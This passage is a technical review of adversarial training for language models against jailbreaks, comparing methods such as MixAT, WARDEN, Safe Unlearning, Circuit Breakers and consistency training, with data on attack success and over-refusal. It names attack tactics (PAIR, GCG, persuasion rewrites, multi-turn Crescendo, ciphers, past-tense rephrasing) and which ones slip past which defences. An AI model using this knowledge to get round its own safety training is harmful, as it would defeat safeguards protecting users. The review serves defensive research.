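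Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained against three kinds of noise and found that simple mixes often produced a model that was very robust to some kinds and weak against others. The simple methods run a separate search for each kind of noise, whereas Maini and colleagues ran a single search that tries every kind at each step and keeps the most damaging one. On MNIST, accuracy against the worst of the three attacks rose from at most 42.1 percent with the simpler mixes to 58.4 percent. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 40.6 to 47.0 percent.

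A language model can always refuse, so training it to resist one tactic need not make it worse at resisting another. The training is more likely to make it worse at answering harmless requests.

### A game with too many combinations

Even if defences don't conflict, a developer may not have enough resources to cover every combination of tactics. Wu, Umrawal and Varshney (2025), in *Concealment of Intent*, modelled this as a game between an attacker and a defender. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, revised and extended the model. In the newer version, the game works like this:

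1. The attacker starts with a harmful request i, which comes up with a fixed probability p(i), and disguises it with a combination of k tactics.
2. The defender has a total effort of c to divide among all pairings of a request with a combination. One unit blocks all attacks that use a pairing, and half a unit blocks half of them.
3. The attacker finds the combination with the weakest defence for the request and uses it.

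If N is the number of possible combinations and both sides play as well as they can, the attacker's success rate is

J = 1 − (c/N) · max p(i)

The theorem assumes that effort on one pairing does not protect any other, that c is no larger than N, and that every attack that gets through is equally useful.

Suppose there is only one harmful request, so max p(i) is 1. The defender has 100 units of effort, and fully blocking one tactic or combination takes 20 units, which makes c equal to 5. With ten tactics, the results are:

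| Tactics per prompt | Combinations | Effort on each | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 45 | 2.2 | 89% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.8 | 96% |

The defender spreads effort evenly because the attacker would exploit any combination that got less. The attacker gains only from the number of combinations, not because pairs are harder to resist. Ten tactics form 252 combinations of five but only one of all ten, so the formula oddly implies that an attacker who had to use all ten would be the easiest to stop.

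With several requests, the best defence in this model is just as odd: put all effort into the most common request and leave the others unprotected, since the attacker can change tactics but not requests. The 2025 version replaces max p(i) with the sum of p(i)², which means dividing effort in proportion to how common each request is. That defence is never better and usually worse. With two requests at 70 and 30 percent, for example, the sum is 0.58 and the maximum is 0.70.

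Wu and colleagues also propose a way to avoid the dilution. The defender gives harmless but plausible answers to some attacks, so that the attacker mistakes a well-defended combination for a weak one and keeps using it. The formula then no longer depends on the number of combinations. This works only while the attacker can't tell a useless answer from a useful one.

### How far protection carries over

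The assumption that matters most is that effort on one combination protects no other. The general model of 2026 drops it by adding a transfer matrix T, where T(t→s) is how much a unit of effort on combination t protects against combination s. The protection against s for request i is then

aᵢₛ = min(1, Σₜ T(t→s) · rᵢₜ)

where rᵢₜ is the effort on combination t for that request. The formula for J covers only the case without transfer.

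Modest transfer would be enough to cancel the dilution from pairs. Suppose effort on one pair gives a fraction τ as much protection to every other pair that shares a tactic with it. With ten tactics, each pair has 16 such neighbours, so its effective effort rises from 2.2 to 2.2 × (1 + 16τ). This reaches 10, the effort per single tactic, when τ is about 0.22. With more tactics the break-even value rises, but it never exceeds 0.25. (This assumes that single tactics don't protect against each other.)

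In an appendix, Wu and colleagues limit the total protection that any combination can receive from a unit of effort on each of the others. They intend this to rule out a defence that trains once and covers everything, but it doesn't. The limit applies only to how much protection each combination receives, so effort on one combination could still protect all the others.

The matrix also leaves out two kinds of transfer. It covers only combinations of the same size, so it can't represent protection that carries over from single tactics to pairs. And it treats each request separately, although transfer between requests, as in the past-tense experiment, is the best-documented kind. If protection carried over fully between requests, the factor max p(i) would disappear from the formula, and with 100 equally common requests the same effort by the defender would achieve 100 times as much.

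Transfer between tactics is much less even. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that R2D2, which trains a model against one form of attack, cut the average attack success rate across three small models from 58 to 10 percent. Several attacks that resemble the training attack, with long templates or added strings of text, almost stopped working. But PAIR still succeeded 21 percent of the time and PAP 19 percent, and the training gave almost no protection against Crescendo, which spreads a request over several messages.

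Training against one attack can affect similar attacks differently. Fu, Ding and Wang (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained models on GCG's optimised strings. Two other attacks that add such strings almost always failed afterwards. Against two more, the length of the training strings was related to robustness only in some models, and the researchers suggest that training may need several attacks.

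The WildJailbreak model resisted attacks that combined three tactics, though most of these combinations were missing from its training data, which is hard to explain without transfer. Wu and colleagues' own experiment on GPT-3.5 also shows less dilution than their formula predicts. Their attacker first probed for weak points, then exploited them. With ten tactics used one at a time, 45 percent of attempts got past the filters and produced a helpful answer. With two tactics per prompt, which gives 45 possible pairs, the rate rose to 50 percent. The formula predicts about 88 percent if the defence is spread evenly and nothing transfers. This is a loose test because nobody trained GPT-3.5 evenly against these tactics, and combining tactics may also have made the answers less useful.

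### Costs measured in language models

In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) ran the closest language-model counterpart to the image experiments. They trained models against two kinds of attack, separately and together. One was PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion strategies, and the other was a continuous attack, which alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Continuous attacks are fast to compute, but most of the altered prompts don't correspond to any real text.

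The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of seven tests, including asking plainly, succeeded. XSTest measures over-refusal. MT-Bench scores conversation quality, and higher is better. The other columns are percentages, and lower is better.

| Trained on | PAP | GCG | Any attack | XSTest prompts not answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
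| Nothing extra | 45.0 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 2.0 | 73.3 |
| Continuous attacks | 30.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 51.6 | 65.7 |
| PAP | 2.5 | 52.5 | 70.0 | 15.6 | 58.6 |
| Continuous attacks or PAP, in separate batches | 10.0 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 57.1 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 52.4 | 55.2 |

MixAT applies continuous attacks to plain requests in half of the batches and to PAP rewrites in the other half. It gave much better overall protection than training on either kind of attack alone, but on one model GCG succeeded on 9 of 40 requests, compared with 3 of 40 after training only on continuous attacks. This increase could come from interference between attacks in the mix, but with so few requests it could also be chance. The model trained only on continuous attacks also got 760 training steps, compared with 300 for MixAT, and all of its attacks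 started from plain requests. On the three other models in the main comparison, GCG worked no better against MixAT than against the researchers' own models trained on continuous attacks.

Over-refusal was a larger drawback, but breadth doesn't seem to be its main cause. Training on continuous attacks alone already left half of the harmless XSTest prompts unanswered. Compared with that, MixAT lowered over-refusal in two of the four models and raised it in the other two. The MixAT training data included ordinary conversations to preserve helpfulness, but the WildJailbreak results suggest disguised harmless prompts would have helped more.

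Loss of capability shows a similar pattern. MixAT lowered Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score from 73.3 to 55.6, but training on PAP alone lowered it to 58.6. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by less than 2 points. In PIPETTE's tests, training on the most varied attacks reduced the Llama model's performance on ordinary tasks the least.

The clearest drawback of adding another attack was longer training. When Dékány and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the mix with GCG attacks, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 22.5 to 2.5 percent, but training took 12 hours and 50 minutes instead of 1 hour and 40 minutes. GCG is slow because it has to search for a new string for each request as the model changes. Generating attacks in advance takes less computing but is less effective. When the researchers generated all the MixAT attacks on the original model before training, the "any attack"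 rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 25 to 52.5 percent.

### Choosing the weights

A developer who wants the best average protection can weight each kind of attack by how often it is likely to occur. If role-play makes up 60 percent of real attacks, the average loss on role-play attacks gets a weight of 0.6. But attackers can switch to whatever works, so a rare attack with a small weight may become common.

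For worst-case protection, each attack type's share of the training mix should depend on how well the current model resists it. One simple rule is to measure the attack success rate (ASR) for each type on separate examples, multiply each share by e^(η × ASR), and rescale the shares to add up to 1. A larger η changes the mix faster. With three equally common types, success rates of 5, 5 and 50 percent, and η = 2, the new shares are about 22, 22 and 55 percent. The developer then trains on the new mix and repeats the process.

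Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested a related method called WARDEN, which weights individual examples instead of kinds of attack. For a batch of m attacks with losses L₁ to Lₘ, it minimises

λε + τ log[(1/m) Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ/τ)], where τ = λ + κ

Each attack's weight is proportional to exp(Lⱼ/τ). With losses of 1 and 3, the harder attack gets 55 percent of the weight when τ is 10 and 88 percent when τ is 1. Lowering τ thus moves the objective from nearly the average towards the worst case. κ keeps the calculation stable, and ε limits how far the weights can move from equal shares. The best version recalculates λ for every batch.

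On Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate over four tests was 20.6 percent with this version and 44.1 percent with the same training without weights. The best value of ε was about 0.1, which for two equally common attacks allows the weights to shift from 50/50 to at most about 72/28. Larger values worked less well, probably because training concentrated on a few hard examples. With λ fixed at 5, the success rate was 53.6 percent, worse than without weights.

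Stronger weighting can also increase over-refusal. On Zephyr-7B, the same method lowered the average attack success rate from 22.6 to 12.1 percent, but the share of simple harmless questions that the model answered fell from 97.5 to 47.5 percent. On Mistral-7B, this share barely changed. Each test had only 40 questions, but the drop on Zephyr-7B is too large to be due to chance.

These results suggest limits on any weighting rule. Every kind of attack, including plain harmful requests, should keep a minimum share. Dékány and colleagues found that models trained mostly on PAP rewrites could become less robust to plain requests, and they chose an even split. Each kind should also have a maximum share, because one with many wrong labels would keep a high loss and take over the mix. If the share of harmful role-play rises, the share of harmless role-play should rise with it.

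Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that weighting attacks can't help with those missing from the mix. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) separates two sources of error: training data that covers too little of what users might write, and a search that fails to find the worst attack near each example. Standard adversarial training mainly reduces the second. A model can therefore resist an optimised string and still answer the same request rephrased in the past tense, however heavily training weights such strings.

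## Defences trained on few or no jailbreaks

If a model could learn to resist unfamiliar tactics from plain harmful requests alone, a developer wouldn't need a broad attack mix. Some researchers come close to claiming this for newer methods that use little or no jailbreak data and change the training objective so that the model learns something more general from each example.

### Unlearning harmful answers

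Disguised versions of a request can look completely different, but the harmful answers to them are usually similar. Unlearning therefore makes the harmful answers less likely, whatever the prompt. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used unlearning to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The training data also included 1,000 ordinary conversations, but no jailbreak prompts.

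Their own method, Safe Unlearning, adds up three terms. Two are ordinary fine-tuning on the refusals and the conversations. The third applies to each harmful answer and is

log(1 + r^β)

where r is the answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. At the start r is 1 and the term is 0.69. It falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely, and so does its pull on the weights, which limits the damage to the rest of the model.

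The table shows averages over six tests on 100 other HarmBench requests: plain requests, ten handwritten jailbreaks, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, and an attack that forces the answer to begin with a harmful opening. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. Circuit Breakers, which Zhang and colleagues count as unlearning, disrupts the model's internal activations on harmful answers.

| Training | ASR, Mistral | ASR, Llama | XSTest over-refusal, Mistral | XSTest over-refusal, Llama |
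|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 81 | 71 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| With refusals | 62 | 62 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Circuit Breakers | 6 | 3 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 6 | 3 | 7.2 | 29.6 |

None of the jailbreaks were in the training data, so the evaluation tests new tactics as well as new requests. Refusal training on the same 100 requests did little, which suggests that the objective and the harmful answers made the difference. Over-refusal can't explain the whole result, because Circuit Breakers did just as well on Llama with hardly any increase in over-refusal on XSTest.

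Zhang and colleagues call the spread to new requests a "ripple effect". For example, a model that unlearns how to steal also becomes less able to explain how to build a bomb. They found that harmful answers on different subjects lie close together in the model's internal activations and share many steps and phrases, such as using a false identity. Making some of these answers less likely therefore makes the others less likely too. In one answer about a crime not covered in training, the probability of an incriminating word fell from 0.51 to 0.00004.

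Safe Unlearning may not have removed much knowledge from the models, though. After the training, Llama still gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions on related subjects, such as how cash machines work. Stock openings such as "Here are some steps" became extremely unlikely after harmful requests, while a similar opening stayed likely after an ordinary question. This looks more like a general tendency to withhold harmful answers than a loss of knowledge. That would explain why training on 100 examples works so well, but it would also mean that a better attack could still extract the knowledge.

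PAIR was the most successful attack on Safe Unlearning, with success rates of 26 percent on Mistral and 15 percent on Llama. Many failures involved open-ended requests with countless possible harmful answers, such as requests for persuasive articles supporting a hateful claim. The method also performed poorly on subtle bias and on requests whose harmfulness depends on context.

No attack in these tests succeeded against Circuit Breakers on more than 19 percent of the unseen requests, but in later work, attacks that Nasr and colleagues tuned to the defence succeeded every time. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR adapt their prompts to a target, but they are standard attacks that nobody had designed around this defence. Over-refusal also looks worse on a harder test. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models with Circuit Breakers refused between 36 and 83 percent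 of borderline but harmless questions, compared with 2 to 7 percent without it.

Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning defends against jailbreaks far better than refusal training when both use 100 plain requests. They did not compare unlearning with training on a broad attack mix, so their results do not show that it would beat refusal training that uses thousands of varied jailbreaks.

### Answering a disguised request like a plain one

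Safety-trained models usually refuse harmful requests when asked plainly. Consistency training builds on this by teaching the model to respond to a disguised request as it already responds to the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. In BCT, the model answers the plain request and is then fine-tuned to give the same answer to the disguised version. ACT matches the model's internal activations on the text that the two prompts share at the end.

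On Gemini 2.5 Flash, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) cut the attack success rate on one test from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. The training set had only 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model, but it included several kinds of jailbreak, such as role-play, added strings of text, and harmful requests hidden in long lists of harmless ones. The test also mixed familiar jailbreaks with new ones. The result therefore shows that a small number of examples can be enough, but it doesn't test training on only a few kinds of jailbreak.

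For jailbreaks, BCT is also very similar to WildJailbreak's reuse of refusals to the plain requests. The main difference is that BCT's refusals come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues used refusals from an older model instead, the results were sometimes better and sometimes worse.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed the objective more substantially. Their method, OPCT, starts with two copies of the same model. The teacher stays fixed and sees the plain request x. The student sees the disguised request x̃ and writes an answer y, one token at a time. For each token, the method computes

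δₜ = log P_student(yₜ | x̃, earlier tokens) − log P_teacher(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Suppose the student begins its answer with "Sure", to which it gave a probability of 0.8 and the teacher 0.001. Then δ is log(0.8/0.001), or 6.7, and training makes this opening less likely. If the student instead begins a refusal with a word to which it gave a probability of 0.1 and the teacher 0.9, δ is −2.2 and training makes that word more likely. The sum of δ over an answer, averaged over the student's answers, is the reverse KL divergence. It is zero only when the student's probabilities for answers to the disguised request match the teacher's for the plain one.

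OPCT is "on-policy" because the student trains on answers it has just written. BCT trains the model only on finished refusals, so the model gets no practice at recovering once it has started to comply. OPCT corrects the model's own mistakes token by token.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests, each with a version disguised by PAIR, and tested them on the other 100 requests, disguised the same way. This is the easiest grade of novelty, a new request with a familiar tactic, although each PAIR prompt also has its own wording. BCT and OPCT were both nearly perfect on this test, so the adaptive test is more informative. In the adaptive test, the researchers trained a separate attacker against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 held-out requests. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the attacker succeeded.

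| Model | No defence | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for BCT's average rate. The abstract implies 13 percent, the main text gives 5 percent, and the detailed results above average 9.6 percent. OPCT's rate is near zero in all three.

This is an impressive result for 100 training requests, but the attacker was a 7B model that began from the same kind of role-play and scenario prompts as the defence's training data. It received examples of these prompts at every step, which probably kept it close to them. The experiment therefore shows strong resistance to an attacker who adapts within one family of tactics, but it did not test other families, such as ciphers or optimised strings.

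The jailbreak training also contained no harmless requests in disguise, so an OPCT model could learn to refuse every request framed as fiction. WildJailbreak's harmless lookalikes prevented this kind of shortcut. Han and colleagues give no over-refusal rate for disguised harmless requests. Some models also lost general ability. On a set of mathematics problems, OPCT lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 80.8 to 59.2 percent, but gpt-oss-20b's by only about 2 points. BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's score from 90.6 to 6.8 percent, so that model's perfect defence after BCT may just reflect that the training broke it.

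The comparison with BCT also gave OPCT much more training. On Qwen3-4B, OPCT made 18 passes through the 100 prompts and sampled eight answers each time, for 14,400 training answers, while BCT made five passes with one answer each, for 500. Training all three models took about 16 hours with OPCT and 20 minutes with BCT. Han and colleagues did not test a broad attack mix with the same 16 hours of training.

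### Simulating jailbreaks inside the model

Chen and colleagues replace example attacks with changes to the model's internal activations. When a model reads a plain harmful request, its activations are in a state h that leads to a refusal. A successful jailbreak puts them in a state that leads to a harmful answer. To imitate this without writing a jailbreak, the method adds a vector:

h′ = h + R · v

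Here v is a direction of length 1 and R is the size of the push. The method searches for 512 directions that each cause a large and consistent change in a later layer, with a penalty for directions that resemble each other. The search does not select for jailbreaks, but on Llama-3-8B an average of 148 of the 512 directions made the model answer a harmful request. In the published examples, some directions produced a disclaimer followed by the answer, and one produced an answer partly in Chinese.

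The defence is a small network f that scores each state h, with higher scores for refusal states. Whenever the model reads a prompt, the system moves the state 20 small steps along the gradient ∇f(h), the direction that raises the score. Training alternates between searching for simulated jailbreaks that the defence barely moves, because the gradient there is weak, and strengthening the gradient at those points. It also keeps the gradient close to zero for harmless prompts. This is adversarial training in which the attacker searches over activations instead of text.

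To show why this might be needed, Chen and colleagues also trained AlphaSteer, an earlier steering method that learns from example jailbreaks, on one, two, three or all six of their attack families. They averaged its results over the families left out of training, so the test attacks changed each time. The table instead uses the same three attacks throughout (PAIR, TAP and FewShot). The scores rate the harmfulness of Mistral-7B's answers from 0 to 100.

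| Defence | Attacks in training | Average score on the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 56.3 |
| AlphaSteer | GCG | 32.8 |
| AlphaSteer | GCG, AutoDAN | 30.8 |
| AlphaSteer | GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer | 29.6 |
| AlphaSteer | All six families | 7.2 |
| Simulated activations | None | 6.6 |

Training AlphaSteer on GCG alone gave considerable protection against the three other attacks, and adding two more families barely improved it. Protection improved greatly only when the test attacks were added to the training mix, as the patching view predicts. The new method matched that result without training on any jailbreaks. Its average over all six families was also as good as AlphaSteer's or better on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

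Three attack families is still a very narrow mix, and AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer work in similar ways, so the third family may have added little breadth. The experiment doesn't show how AlphaSteer would do with hundreds of tactics. Chen and colleagues also didn't try training the whole model on a broad mix.

The simulated attacks are varied, so the method may still depend on their breadth. When the researchers simulated only activations that make the model begin its response with one fixed, compliant phrase, the simulations covered fewer kinds of real jailbreak and the defence was weaker. This is modest evidence that variety helps even when a defence uses no jailbreak prompts.

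On Mistral, GCG's score rose from 7.1 to 12.6 when the attacker optimised against the defended model, and to 15.5 when the attacker also searched for states that the defence struggles to correct. These scores are far below the undefended model's 63.3, but GCG was the only adaptive attack in this test. Chen and colleagues expect ciphers to be a weak point, because adding a vector may not reach the states that encoded text produces. Over-refusal on borderline questions also rose, from 1.7 to 20.7 percent on Mistral, even though the training data included questions from the same benchmark.

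### Combining a new objective with a broad mix

A developer can combine these methods with a broad attack mix. OPCT needs pairs of plain and disguised requests, and WildJailbreak contains many thousands of them. The dataset also has harmless pairs, which would teach the student to answer a disguised harmless request as helpfully as the teacher answers the plain one. This could also reduce over-refusal if the teacher handles the plain requests well.

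*MixAT* provides the best evidence that the approaches can be combined. Its continuous attacks resemble Chen and colleagues' simulations, and training on them gave better protection when PAP rewrites were added. But combining methods doesn't always help. When Irpan and colleagues used BCT and ACT together on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate was 6.6 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for BCT alone, and the model answered about the same share of harmless prompts. They suspect that BCT's much larger training signal outweighed ACT's.

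No published experiment seems to vary breadth under two different objectives. *AttentionSwitch* varied it under only one, ordinary fine-tuning on target answers, and found that two extra families of harmful examples made almost no difference. Its defence is unusual in that training adjusts only about 10,000 parameters. With 120 examples, it raised OpenChat-3.5's rejection of attacks from 43 to 97 percent, and the model still responded normally to 97 percent of ordinary prompts. When the whole model was fine-tuned on the same examples, it rejected slightly more attacks but responded normally to only 11 percent of ordinary prompts. Limiting what training can change may therefore be another way to learn from a narrow mix, although the comparison is weak because full fine-tuning ruined the model.

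A researcher could test whether a better objective can replace breadth by training four copies of one model, using either 8 or 200 tactics and either ordinary fine-tuning or OPCT. All four runs should use the same requests, number of examples and amount of compute, and include disguised harmless prompts. The researcher would then attack each copy with new tactics and with an attacker free to use any tactic. If going from 8 to 200 tactics lowers the attack success rate by 20 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning but only 2 points with OPCT, and OPCT is already robust with 8 tactics, then the objective can largely replace breadth. If the rate falls by 20 points with both, the developer needs a broad mix whichever objective they use.
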